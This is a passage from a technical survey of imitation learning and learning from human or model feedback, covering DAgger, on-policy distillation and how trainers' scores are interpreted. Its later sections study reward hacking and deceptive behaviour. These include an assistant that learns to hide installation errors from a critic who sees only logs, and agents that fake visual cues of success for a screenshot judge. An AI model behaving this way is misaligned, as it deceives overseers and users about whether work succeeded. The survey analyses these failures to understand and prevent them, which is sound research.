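Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that either method can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent what it should learn. They also construct a case where the true reward depends on only a few features and the two-stage method needs significantly fewer comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise concludes that the choice depends on the models' expressiveness, the amount of data and how wrong the assumptions are.

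### Simple rewards in longer tasks

A simple reward can be an advantage even without comparisons, if the critic approves of every demonstration. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers questions with many correct answers, where the learner has to give only one. A guarantee for cloning requires a small set of candidate policies, which means making assumptions about which correct answers the expert tends to choose. Joshi and colleagues require only a small set of candidate rewards, each of which specifies the correct answers. With 100 questions and ten correct answers to each, a single reward is compatible with about 10<sup>301</sup> policies, even counting only those that choose evenly among some of the correct answers.

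Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood training can fail in this setting, while the number of examples their own learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics study, cites a similar result by Setlur and colleagues for experts who solve the same problem in different ways. With $n$ examples, the shortfall from imitation shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the shortfall with a learned checker shrinks as $1/n$. A hundred times as much data would therefore reduce the shortfall by a factor of at most 10 with imitation and by a factor of 100 with a learned checker.

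These advantages don't always carry over to tasks with several steps. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that knowing the reward exactly may not be enough even for two decisions, because the learner knows which states are good but not which first action leads to them. In their worst case, the learner needs a number of attempts proportional to the number of states, even if it can ask an expert for the right action during each attempt. This is much less of a problem for language models, because adding a word to a text always has the same known result. A robot has to learn what its movements do, so a simple way to check the outcome helps it less.

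A model of the expert's value function can fill this gap, because it accounts for each action's consequences as well as its immediate reward. OVI, an algorithm by Viano and colleagues, learns with such a model and queries the expert in states the learner reaches. In four simulated control tasks, it outperformed cloning and DAgger most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Viano and colleagues also prove that the queries are necessary in general, because a learner that has only a fixed set of demonstrations, and can represent the expert's value function but not its policy, may again need data in proportion to the number of states.

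Experiments with language models show that a checker's usefulness also depends on the models involved. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models on comparisons between answers, in areas where no program can verify the result. The trained model's win rate against its untrained version rose with size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. One would expect this if models' advantage in checking answers over producing them grows with size.

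A small model may have too little of that advantage. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers, but using it as the reward model brought no improvement over simply prompting the same model to judge. The study also used the same method to train three larger reward models on answers from different sources. All three became more accurate on answers like those they were trained on, but only the one trained on the policy's own answers improved the policy. The other two were trained on other models' answers.

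## Feedback on the learner's own behaviour

It matters whether a method uses judgments, and also whose behaviour those judgments are about, as it does for the reward models trained on different models' answers. Methods exist for every combination of the two.

| | Behaviour of the actor | Behaviour of the learner |
|---|---|---|
| No judgments from a critic | Plain cloning | GAIL |
| Judgments from a critic | Filtering, weighting, recorded corrections | DAgger, RLHF, on-policy distillation |

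Even a perfect demonstrator's recording leaves out situations that the learner reaches through its own mistakes. If the driver never leaves the middle of the lane, for example, the recording shows no driving at the edge of the road, so a critic reviewing it can't give feedback on how to drive there.

Feedback in those states provides the missing guidance, but it only teaches the learner to act more like whoever gives it. If the actor in the three-action example also answered the learner's questions, the learner's average score from the critic would still be -0.3. The methods below therefore assume that the expert who answers prefers the actions that the critic scores highly.

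### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the bound behind the old belief that cloning fails on long tasks. If a clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits, and the loss per decision is at most 1, the clone's total loss over $H$ decisions can exceed the expert's by up to $H^2\varepsilon$. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the limit would be $H\varepsilon$.

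With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, the outcome depends on what a mistake does and when it happens:

| Effect of a mistake | Expected bad decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Spoils one decision | 1 |
| Puts the learner on the wrong course until another mistake reverses it | 29 |
| Ruins the rest of the episode, equally likely at every step | 37 |
| Ruins the rest of the episode, always at the first step | 100 |

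The figure of 37 comes from adding up the chance of being off course at each step, which is $1 - 0.99^t$ at step $t$. The figure of 29 comes from a formula by Kääriäinen for predicting a sequence one item at a time, where each prediction becomes the input for the next.

In the last row, the clone gets the first decision of every episode wrong and would get the rest right if it were still in the expert's states. It is 99% accurate on the expert's recording but fails in every episode it runs itself. Its excess cost is 100, which equals $H^2\varepsilon$, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. The network that relied on the brake light resembles this case.

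### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner clones the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels each state it visits with the right action.
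3. The learner adds these labels to all its earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The expert may also take some of the actions in the early rounds, because a poor early policy can reach states that a better one will never visit. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger often worked best without this help. It outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a person as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

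Keeping all the old data makes the guarantee possible. Each new policy is the best fit to every state visited so far, so over many rounds the policies do nearly as well, on average, as the best single policy could do on all those states. At least one of them must then have a low error rate in the states it visits itself. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

How much reward the learner loses then depends on *recoverability*. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To compare the learner with the expert, imagine handing control to the expert after 99 steps instead of 100, then after 98, and so on down to zero. Each change replaces one of the learner's actions with the expert's. Adding up the differences gives

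$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[Q^E(s_h,a^E_h) - Q^E(s_h,a_h)\big] \le uH\varepsilon,$$

where $s_h$ is a state the learner reaches, $a_h$ its action there, $a^E_h$ the expert's action, and $Q^E$ the total reward if the expert makes all later decisions. A term is zero when the two actions agree and at most $u$ when they differ. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the learner's own states, which may be higher than a clone's error rate in the expert's states because the learner sees a wider range of situations.

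For a 1% error rate over 100 decisions, the bound is 1 if an expert driver can undo a slight drift at a cost of 1, and 5 if undoing it costs 5. If a mistake takes the car over a cliff, $u$ can be 100, and the bound is as bad as for plain cloning, because an expert's labels don't help in a state from which even the expert can't recover.

DAgger's practical weakness remains the labelling, which is usually too much work for a person.

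### Three regimes of covariate shift

Statisticians call this problem *covariate shift*, meaning that a model's inputs in use are distributed differently from those in its training data. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that how much this matters depends on whether the model can represent the expert and whether the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner will reach. Let $C$ be the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. The table gives the order of the excess cost when the cost of undoing a single mistake is about 1.

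| Regime | Model can represent the expert | Expert's data cover the learner's states | Plain cloning | Reweighted cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Yes | No compounding | No compounding | No compounding |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, if rarely | $CH\varepsilon$ | $H\varepsilon$ | $H\varepsilon$ |
| Hard | No | No | $H^2\varepsilon$ | $H^2\varepsilon$ | $H\varepsilon$ |

In the middle regime, a model with limited capacity fits common states well but rare ones poorly. Some of those rare states, such as recoveries from the edge of the road, become common once the model drives. Spencer and colleagues propose running the learner in a simulator, estimating how often it visits each state, and giving more weight to recorded decisions in the states it visits often. This is weighted cloning with weights from the learner's behaviour instead of the critic's scores. With $\varepsilon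 = 0.01$, $H = 100$ and $C = 10$, plain cloning can lose about 10, while perfect weights reduce that to about 1 without any new expert queries. Reweighting can't help with states missing from the recording, so the hard regime still requires queries.

Plain cloning did very well when Spencer and colleagues tested it on seven standard control tasks. With 25 expert demonstrations per task, the clone balanced a pole as well as the expert and earned 92% of the expert's reward for a simulated hopper, 97% for a walker and 103% for a running cheetah. The weakest result was 80%, for a four-legged ant, where the expert's own score varied a lot between attempts. Better optimisation and different networks usually brought cloning to a reasonable level where earlier papers had reported poor results.

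They conclude that these tests all belong to the easy regime and provide little evidence about how errors compound on real robots. This also means the tests couldn't show whether reweighting works, because the clone left almost no room for improvement. That paper's case for reweighting rests on its proofs.

Spencer and colleagues also dispute the name "causal confusion" for failures like the one with the brake light. They argue that the data contained all the relevant variables, so a flexible enough model with unlimited data would have learned the right rule. In their view, the network failed because limited data or capacity left errors concentrated in the states where they did the most harm. On either account, expert labels for the states the learner itself visits should help.

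### Recordings of recoveries

An easier way to cover states off the expert's path is to record recoveries from them. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two-armed robots. In simulation, a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations had an average success rate of 27% across ten tasks. When the researchers held the gripper open for about a second as it began to grasp, the rate fell to 15%.

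For real tasks, people made recordings in which they put the robot into a bad state by hand and then steered it until it succeeded. Liufu and colleagues trained policies with and without these recordings and tested them on folding a towel. In half the tests, a person disturbed the robot once per trial.

| Training data | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
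| Plus whole recovery recordings | 0% | Not tested |
| Plus only the part after the recovery began | 40% | 20% |
| All recordings, four times the recovery data, no value labels | 20% | 20% |
| The same data with value labels | 70% | 70% |

Adding whole recordings made the policy useless, because each recording contains both the mistake and the recovery, and behavioural cloning copies both. The value labels separate the two by giving the corrective part a value of 1 and the part that led to trouble a value of 0. The policy receives a value of 1 when it acts. Data from the right states therefore helped this policy only once the labels marked which actions were good.

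The labels improved results only when there was a fair amount of data. With the original 50 recovery recordings per task, the fully labelled method succeeded in 30% of disturbed trials across four tasks, compared with 37.5% for the simpler method of cutting off the mistakes. Each task and setting had ten trials, so chance could easily explain that difference.

### On-policy distillation

Language models make queries much cheaper, because the expert can be another model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model reads it and computes how probable it would have found each token given the text so far. The student's token $y_t$ after text $s_t$ then gets the score

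$$\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t|s_t) - \log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t|s_t).$$

The score is positive when the teacher is more likely than the student to choose the token. Its average over the student's choices is the negative of the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, often called the reverse KL. Raising the average score therefore brings the student closer to the teacher in the states the student reaches.

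Suppose the student in the three-action example starts as a clone of the actor, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the actions -1, 0 and +1. The teacher has learned the critic's preferences, and its probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The actions then score -1.6, -0.4 and +1.25. Training stops when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, at which point the student's average action is +0.6. If the teacher had also cloned the actor, every action would score zero and the student wouldn't change.

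There is also a forward version, in which the teacher supplies the token it would have written next at each point in the student's text, and the student learns to predict that token. This is very close to DAgger, with a teacher model in place of the human expert. The forward version shows the student what to do instead of only evaluating what it did, as the reverse version does.

The choice between forward and reverse KL also matters when the student can't match the teacher. Suppose the teacher passes an obstacle on either side equally often, and the student can only produce a single bell curve of steering angles. Forward KL, like squared error, centres the curve on the average angle. Reverse KL centres it near one of the two routes if they are far enough apart, because it heavily penalises actions the teacher would almost never take.

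In on-policy distillation, a teacher scores every token, while reinforcement learning often uses a single score per answer. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that on-policy distillation can train models more efficiently, for reasons that theory doesn't yet fully explain. Developers of large models, including Qwen3, have adopted it.

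### When the error rate cannot reach zero

The horizon-free theorem, which proves that cloning can do well on tasks of any length, is compatible with the quadratic bound. The theorem shows how low the error rate can go, whereas the bound takes that rate as given. An error rate of 1% over 100 decisions is an average of one mistake per expert episode. If the expert makes no slips and the model can represent the expert's policy, training on enough recorded episodes will make mistakes so rare that most episodes have none to compound.

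Two papers from June 2026 each drop one of these conditions. Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues consider an expert whose policy the student can't represent.

### Experts who slip

The amount of data needed to learn the intended policy from a noisy expert's recordings can grow exponentially with the horizon. If the expert slips in 10% of decisions and each episode has 50 decisions, only about one episode in 194 is free of slips, and the guarantee by Sriraman and colleagues requires about 240 times as much data as for an expert who never slips.

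Querying the expert in the learner's own states avoids this growth. In a recorded demonstration, a mistake at step 3 puts the expert in the wrong state, and all the later actions follow from it. When the learner is in control, the expert only labels step 3 with an action. That label is wrong 10% of the time, but the learner's action determines the next state, so a wrong label doesn't affect later ones.

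If the intended policy is deterministic, Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds need not depend on the horizon at all. Let $\alpha$ be an upper limit on the noise and $\rho$ the highest probability that a slip produces any particular action. Noise then multiplies the required number of rounds by about

$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha(1+\rho))^2}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, this is 1.24, compared with 240 for recordings. The learner doesn't have to know the exact noise level or what the slips look like.

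The guarantee is weaker when the intended policy is itself random. It requires knowing the noise, and the number of rounds grows with $H^2$. At 50 decisions, $H^2$ is 2,500, so this guarantee is no better than the one for recordings. At 200 decisions, $H^2$ is 40,000, while the exponential factor exceeds a billion.

The deterministic result requires $\alpha(1+\rho)$ to be below 1, which ensures that the intended action is the expert's most common answer. The actor in the three-action example does not meet this condition. If that actor is described as intending +1, the noise level must be 0.8, with 62.5% of the slips going to -1, so $\alpha(1+\rho)$ is 1.3. Asking this actor the same question a thousand times would only confirm a preference for -1. Repeated queries remove random slips but not a consistent difference between actor and critic.

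Sriraman and colleagues ran their experiments on the arithmetic and school maths tasks where cloning a noisy expert had failed completely. They compared cloning with standard on-policy distillation, where the student samples its text at random, and with their own variant, NAIL, where the student always writes its most probable token.

| Method | Arithmetic, clean expert | Arithmetic, 20% noise | Maths, clean teacher | Maths, noisy teacher |
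|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Learned fastest | Learned nothing | Far below the other methods | 0% |
| Standard distillation, forward | Stayed near chance | Learned nothing | About 40% | 0% |
| Standard distillation, reverse | Learned more slowly | Learned nothing | Slightly below 40% | 0% |
| NAIL, forward | Perfect | Perfect | About 40% | See below |
| NAIL, reverse | Perfect, but slower | Perfect | Slightly below 40% | Above the untrained student |

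The untrained student solved 9.09% of the maths problems. With the noisy teacher, the reverse version of NAIL did better than that. The paper's main text names only the reverse version as effective, but its appendix reports that the forward version improved too.

A student can learn from a maths teacher that never gets an answer right, because the reverse version uses the teacher's probabilities directly. The teacher's high sampling temperature makes its samples gibberish. It flattens the probabilities but keeps their order, so the teacher still assigns a higher probability to a sensible token than to a senseless one.

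Standard distillation failed on the noisy tasks even though it also collects feedback on the student's own text. Random sampling adds the student's errors to the teacher's. In the arithmetic task, the simulated teacher gave random digits as soon as the student's text contained an error, so a student that made an early error received no useful feedback for the rest of the answer. This is also why the forward version stayed near chance with a supposedly clean expert. In further tests, randomness in the student's text did harm only when there was a lot of it.

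That teacher was deliberately extreme. Real teachers often notice an earlier error or continue sensibly after it, so standard distillation would do better with them. A little noise sometimes helped plain cloning on shorter arithmetic problems, perhaps because it exposed the student to some unusual states.

### Experts the student cannot represent

With a clean maths teacher, on-policy distillation still beat cloning by a wide margin. The student was about a quarter of the teacher's size, so it probably couldn't represent the teacher's policy. Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment around this possibility.

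They trained a base model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and used the result as the expert. They then trained the original base model in two ways, by fine-tuning on the expert's written answers and by on-policy distillation from the expert. Student and expert had the same architecture, so the student could represent the expert. In a separate test, they fine-tuned on answers from a source that the student presumably could not represent.

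| Task | Student | Expert it can represent | Other source of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | The same model after reinforcement learning | Correct solutions from the dataset |
| GSM-8K | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | The same model after reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, over 95% accurate |
| Competition maths | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | The same model after reinforcement learning | None |

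When the student could represent the expert, fine-tuning on the expert's answers matched the expert's accuracy on all three tasks. On-policy distillation was no more accurate and no faster. So compounding errors did not noticeably hurt this student, even on answers with hundreds of tokens. Fine-tuning on answers from the other sources left the student much less accurate than the expert.

The experiment changes more than representability, though. A model trained by reinforcement learning usually stays close to where it started, so its answers are already fairly probable under the base model and easy to learn. Answers from DeepSeek or a dataset differ in style and reasoning as well. The study didn't run on-policy distillation with those outside sources, so it doesn't show that distillation would have succeeded where fine-tuning failed.

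The theory fills part of this gap with a case that has only one decision, where errors have no chance to compound. Each question has three possible answers. The expert nearly always gives answer A, which is correct but beyond the student. The student can give only B or C, one of which is also correct, and the expert gives that one in a fraction $1/C$ of cases. Zhang and colleagues prove that any method that learns from recorded answers can then have a shortfall of order

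$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{C\log|\Pi|}{N}\right\},$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded answers and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the student can represent.

Suppose there are 50 equally common questions and $C = 100$. After 5,000 recorded answers, the student has seen a usable answer to about 63% of the questions. It has to guess on the rest, so it gets about 18% of all questions wrong. A student that can propose an answer and see what probability the expert gives it needs only one query per question, or 50 in total, to learn every right answer. If it proposes B, a probability of 0.01 means B is right and a probability of zero means C is right.

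In practice, a student has to produce good answers before the expert can score them. The guarantee for learning from these scores therefore depends on how often the base model already produces the answers the best student would give. If it almost never does, this method also needs many queries to the expert.

Distillation also depends on how well the expert's probabilities track reward. Zhang and colleagues split the expert's log-probability for an answer into $\alpha$ times the reward, a term that depends only on the question, and a remainder that reflects the expert's other preferences, such as brevity. Distillation works if, among the student policies with close to the highest expert score, this remainder doesn't favour those with lower reward. If a policy's expert score is within $g$ of the highest score any student policy can reach, and the remainder favours it over the highest-reward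 student policy by at most $d$, then its reward is at most $(g+d)/\alpha$ below the highest.

In one example of how imitation can go wrong, an action is a point on a plane and earns a reward if it lies above the horizontal axis. The expert's actions scatter around (-2, 2). A student that can only centre its actions on the vertical axis will choose (0, 2), the closest point to the expert's centre, and succeed 97.7% of the time. A student restricted to the rising diagonal will choose (0, 0) and succeed 50% of the time, although points further up the diagonal would earn more. The second student does worse because copying the expert's horizontal position, which doesn't affect the reward, interferes with copying its height.

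A better expert isn't always a better teacher. In one test, Zhang and colleagues distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers separately into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student's accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math as the teacher, and to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The estimated bound on the shortfall was lower for Skywork, as the condition predicts. But the test compared only two teachers, and the estimate used saved versions of students already trained with each one, so it can't yet help a developer choose a teacher in advance.

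A student can also reach similar accuracy to its expert without resembling it closely. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a much smaller model distilled from it differed by only 5.5 percentage points in accuracy on the same competition problems, but by about 30 points in the distribution of their answer lengths and by 29 points in how often they used the word "wait".

### Does fine-tuning on answers generalise?

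Many researchers believe that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches models to memorise. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) reported that, on problems unlike those in training, models trained with SFT did worse than models trained with reinforcement learning (RL). Other studies found that SFT also makes models forget more of what they learned earlier than RL does.

Comparisons of reinforcement learning with fine-tuning usually change two things at once. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and scores them, while fine-tuning trains it on someone else's answers without a score. Zhang and colleagues could separate the two differences because one of their fine-tuned models learned from answers that a reinforcement-trained version of the same model had written.

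On Countdown problems with larger numbers than in training, that student and the distilled one both did about as well as the expert, while fine-tuning on the dataset's solutions gave much worse results. Training on GSM-8K answers from the representable expert also caused less forgetting. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most half a point, while training on DeepSeek's answers lowered them by more than two points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, causes the poor generalisation.

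*On the Generalization of SFT* attributes fine-tuning's worse generalisation to the loss, which gives enormous weight to answers the model finds improbable. The two explanations are compatible. Answers from a closely related model are rarely very improbable, so they seldom receive such extreme weights, while answers from an outside expert often do. A developer could either change how the loss weights answers or choose answers closer to what the model would write.

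This evidence is strong enough to reject the slogan as a general law about fine-tuning. It is a weaker defence of fine-tuning in practice, because the expert first had to be trained with reinforcement learning. That training used scores on the model's own attempts, and fine-tuning passed on the result. Larger numbers are also only a mild change from the training problems, so a test with new rules might still show a difference between the two methods.

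## When the feedback misleads

The critic's feedback helps only if it is correct and the learner interprets it as the critic intended. Otherwise, a learner that follows the feedback closely can behave worse than a clone that ignores it.

### What a trainer means by "good"

TAMER and COACH both learn from a person who watches the learner and scores its actions, but they treat the same "good" differently. TAMER, like the feedback-predicting network in the driving study, takes the action with the highest predicted score. It doesn't add up future scores, because it assumes the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. Under that assumption, a score measures the action's long-run value, which shouldn't depend on how well the learner currently performs.

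MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people score this way. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells of a grid. They had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds it walked through the forbidden cells, took a detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the detour.

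Participants scored each step from -50 to +50. The first step of the third round was the same for everyone, but its average score was +9.8 if the dog had been walking through the forbidden cells, -18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and -10.8 if it had been taking the best route. People praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and scolded the dog for it otherwise.

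COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) therefore treats a score $f$ as the action's advantage over the learner's current policy. After each action it changes the policy's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. In the three-action example, the action 0 has an advantage of +0.3 while the learner behaves like the actor, and -0.6 once the learner averages +0.6. COACH first raises the probability of 0 and later lowers it. TAMER has to fit both scores with a single number.

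TAMER can also unlearn good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a small wheeled robot to drive forward when it saw a cylinder and to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession for staying still. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the reward for staying still below its estimate for driving.

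COACH learned all five behaviours that the researchers tried on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used training strategies that COACH is designed for, so this doesn't show how well COACH works with ordinary users. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH that also credits earlier actions with later feedback converges if trainers give advantages as feedback. This is because later advantages average zero under the current policy, so they don't distort the credit for earlier actions.

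The same ambiguity can affect scores for a recording. If the actor improves during it, a critic may give an action a high score early on and an equally good action a low score later. A filter with a fixed threshold would then keep the early example and discard the later one.

### Circling for praise

A learner can also treat scores as ordinary rewards and maximise their total over an episode. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards a goal 19 steps away and -0.5 for each step back, and the episode ends at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, meaning each reward counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, walking straight to the goal is worth 17.4. Stepping forwards and backwards forever is worth 25.4, so the learner never reaches the goal. With a discount factor of 0.7, walking straight there is worth 3.3 and stepping back and forth is worth 1.3, so the learner walks to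 the goal.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such a loop a positive circuit. These loops are common because people tend to give more praise than criticism. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so, including eight whose agents could barely play Tetris.

Knox and Stone fitted reward models to 19 people's feedback on a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. When the learner counted all future rewards equally, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, even though the learner collected more predicted praise than when it considered only the next reward. The 19 people had trained an agent that considered only immediate rewards, so their feedback might have suited that agent. In a second experiment, 42 people trained agents to find a goal in a grid, with different agents giving different weight to future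 rewards. Success again fell as that weight increased, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained a positive circuit, a loop of behaviour that earns net positive reward each time it is repeated.

One remedy is to ignore future scores, as TAMER does. Another is to send the learner back to the start when it reaches the goal, so that arriving no longer ends the praise. Agents with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 then did about equally well, but looking further ahead helped when Knox and Stone blocked the usual route after training. Nine of the 19 successful agents with a factor of 0.99 found another way to the goal, while none with a factor below 0.9 did. Those nine had apparently learned something about the goal as well as the route.

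This remedy worked when the agent could update its estimates for all 30 states many times between steps, which isn't feasible in larger tasks. An agent that mostly updated states near its current position took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for one that updated every state. It was slower because praise made familiar states look better than ones it had never visited.

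Experiments on how people teach support reading scores as comments on behaviour rather than as rewards to maximise. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, compared the two interpretations in a virtual animal-training task. In both experiments, a model of commenting on actions fitted people's feedback better.

### Random errors and learnable errors

A learner that interprets scores correctly still depends on their accuracy. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) compared feedback from 50 people on three games and found that nearly identical moments in the same attempt often got very different scores. Some of this variation may come from people reacting to what the agent had just been doing, as MacGlashan and colleagues found, but a learner given only the current moment can't distinguish that from noise.

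Random errors do limited harm. Suppose an evaluator approves 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, whatever the learner does. A policy with a true success rate of $s$ then gets an average score of $0.2 + 0.7s$. A better policy still gets a higher average score, so with enough data the learner finds the best one.

A developer who knows these error rates can correct for them by subtracting 0.2 from each verdict and dividing by 0.7. An approval then counts as 1.14 and a rejection as -0.29, so the corrected verdicts average 1 for successes and 0 for failures. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applied a similar correction to automatic verdicts on whether an agent had completed a computer task. The correction raised the trained agents' scores in all six comparisons, by 0.014 to 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is less useful with a poor evaluator.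 If both error rates were 45%, an approval would count as 5.5 and a rejection as -4.5, so a few wrong verdicts could dominate the training.

Errors that depend on the learner's behaviour are more dangerous, because the learner can cause them. The same study warns that an evaluator that judges from screenshots may mistake superficial visual cues for success. An agent can then raise its score by producing those cues without doing the task, and more data strengthens the training signal for doing so. Similarly, in Beck's cosine experiment, more data averaged out a noisy critic's errors but not a biased critic's.

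### A critic who sees only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies critics who can't see everything the learner did. In one example, an AI assistant is supposed to install software, and the critic sees only the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, so a blank log could mean that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or that the assistant never tried to install the software.

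Suppose the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 4, a failure with a visible error is worth -2, and a hidden failure is worth -4 because the user doesn't find out that anything is wrong. Not trying is worth 0. A critic shown a blank log assigns a 10% chance to a hidden failure, and so values the log at 0.1 × (-4) = -0.4.

| | Errors shown, true value | Errors shown, critic's estimate | Errors hidden, true value | Errors hidden, critic's estimate |
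|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation works | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Installation fails | -2 | -2 | -4 | -0.4 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |

The critic prefers the worse action even though the critic's values are sound. A learner trained on these judgments hides its errors. It would stop only if the critic thought a blank log meant a hidden failure at least half the time. Lang and colleagues found such a threshold in their own version of the example, and the simulated learners switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

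They also prove a general result. Let $J$ be a policy's true average return and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ the critic's average estimate of it. The difference between them is the critic's average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

RLHF with unlimited comparisons finds a policy that maximises $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$. Suppose this policy isn't truly optimal, and the optimal policy doesn't maximise $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$. Then the learned policy has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the optimal one, so its $J_{\mathrm{obs}} - J$ is larger. The critic must therefore overestimate the learned policy more than the optimal one, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which they call overjustification. The theorem assumes that each state always looks the same to the critic, and its conclusion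 also applies to DPO.

Overjustification means giving up too much to look good. In another example, a successful installation normally prints no message, so a suspicious critic assumes the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to print a long log that the critic would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an hour-long meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

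Cloning without feedback avoids this incentive, so it doesn't push a clone of someone who never hides errors towards hiding them. Filtering attempts by score still favours hiding errors. If the actor hid errors in half the installations and the developer dropped every attempt scored below -1, the filter would remove only the visible failures, and the resulting clone would hide errors two-thirds of the time.

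The best reply is that a developer can account for what the critic could see. If the learner is given the critic's beliefs about what happened in each log, it can apply the feedback to those believed events instead of the real ones. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed to find the best policy. The adjusted version found it in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck.

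It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same to the critic whether or not the assistant had turned on error hiding. If the critic thinks both are equally likely, the feedback reveals only the average value of the two. An average of 4 fits values of 4 and 4, but it also fits 0 for success with errors shown and 8 for success with errors hidden. A learner that settles on the second pair will hide its errors, even if it knows the true value of every failure.

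Nobody knows a real critic's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values, provided the feedback would determine the values if the beliefs were known exactly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) relaxes the requirement further, so that the developer needs only a model flexible enough to represent the true beliefs, among others. This work is still theoretical.

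The more direct solution is to give the critic more information. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators judge an AI consultant's advice after seeing a simulation of what happens when a user follows it. In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, consultants trained this way gave advice that served users better than consultants trained on immediate feedback did. The simulation has to be accurate, though, and the paper notes that a simple one may miss the consequences of long, complicated processes.

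More information helps only to the extent that it removes errors the learner can predict. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an evaluator who gives honest feedback but sometimes makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict. A sufficiently capable agent scores best by predicting the evaluator's verdict, including the mistakes, instead of the truth. The paper proves that such an agent will generalise in undesirable ways.

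### Pushing too hard on a learned reward

A learned reward is a model's estimate of the critic's judgment, so it adds errors of its own. The harder a learner searches for actions with a high predicted reward, the more of the actions it finds will score highly because of an error, a problem called *over-optimisation*.

In the three-action example with actions up to +5, suppose the critic's true score is $1 - |a - 1|$. A learned reward equal to the action fits the recorded scores, and it rises with the true score as a learner moves up from the clone's -0.3 to +1. Beyond +1, the learned reward keeps rising while the true score falls, reaching -3 at +5.

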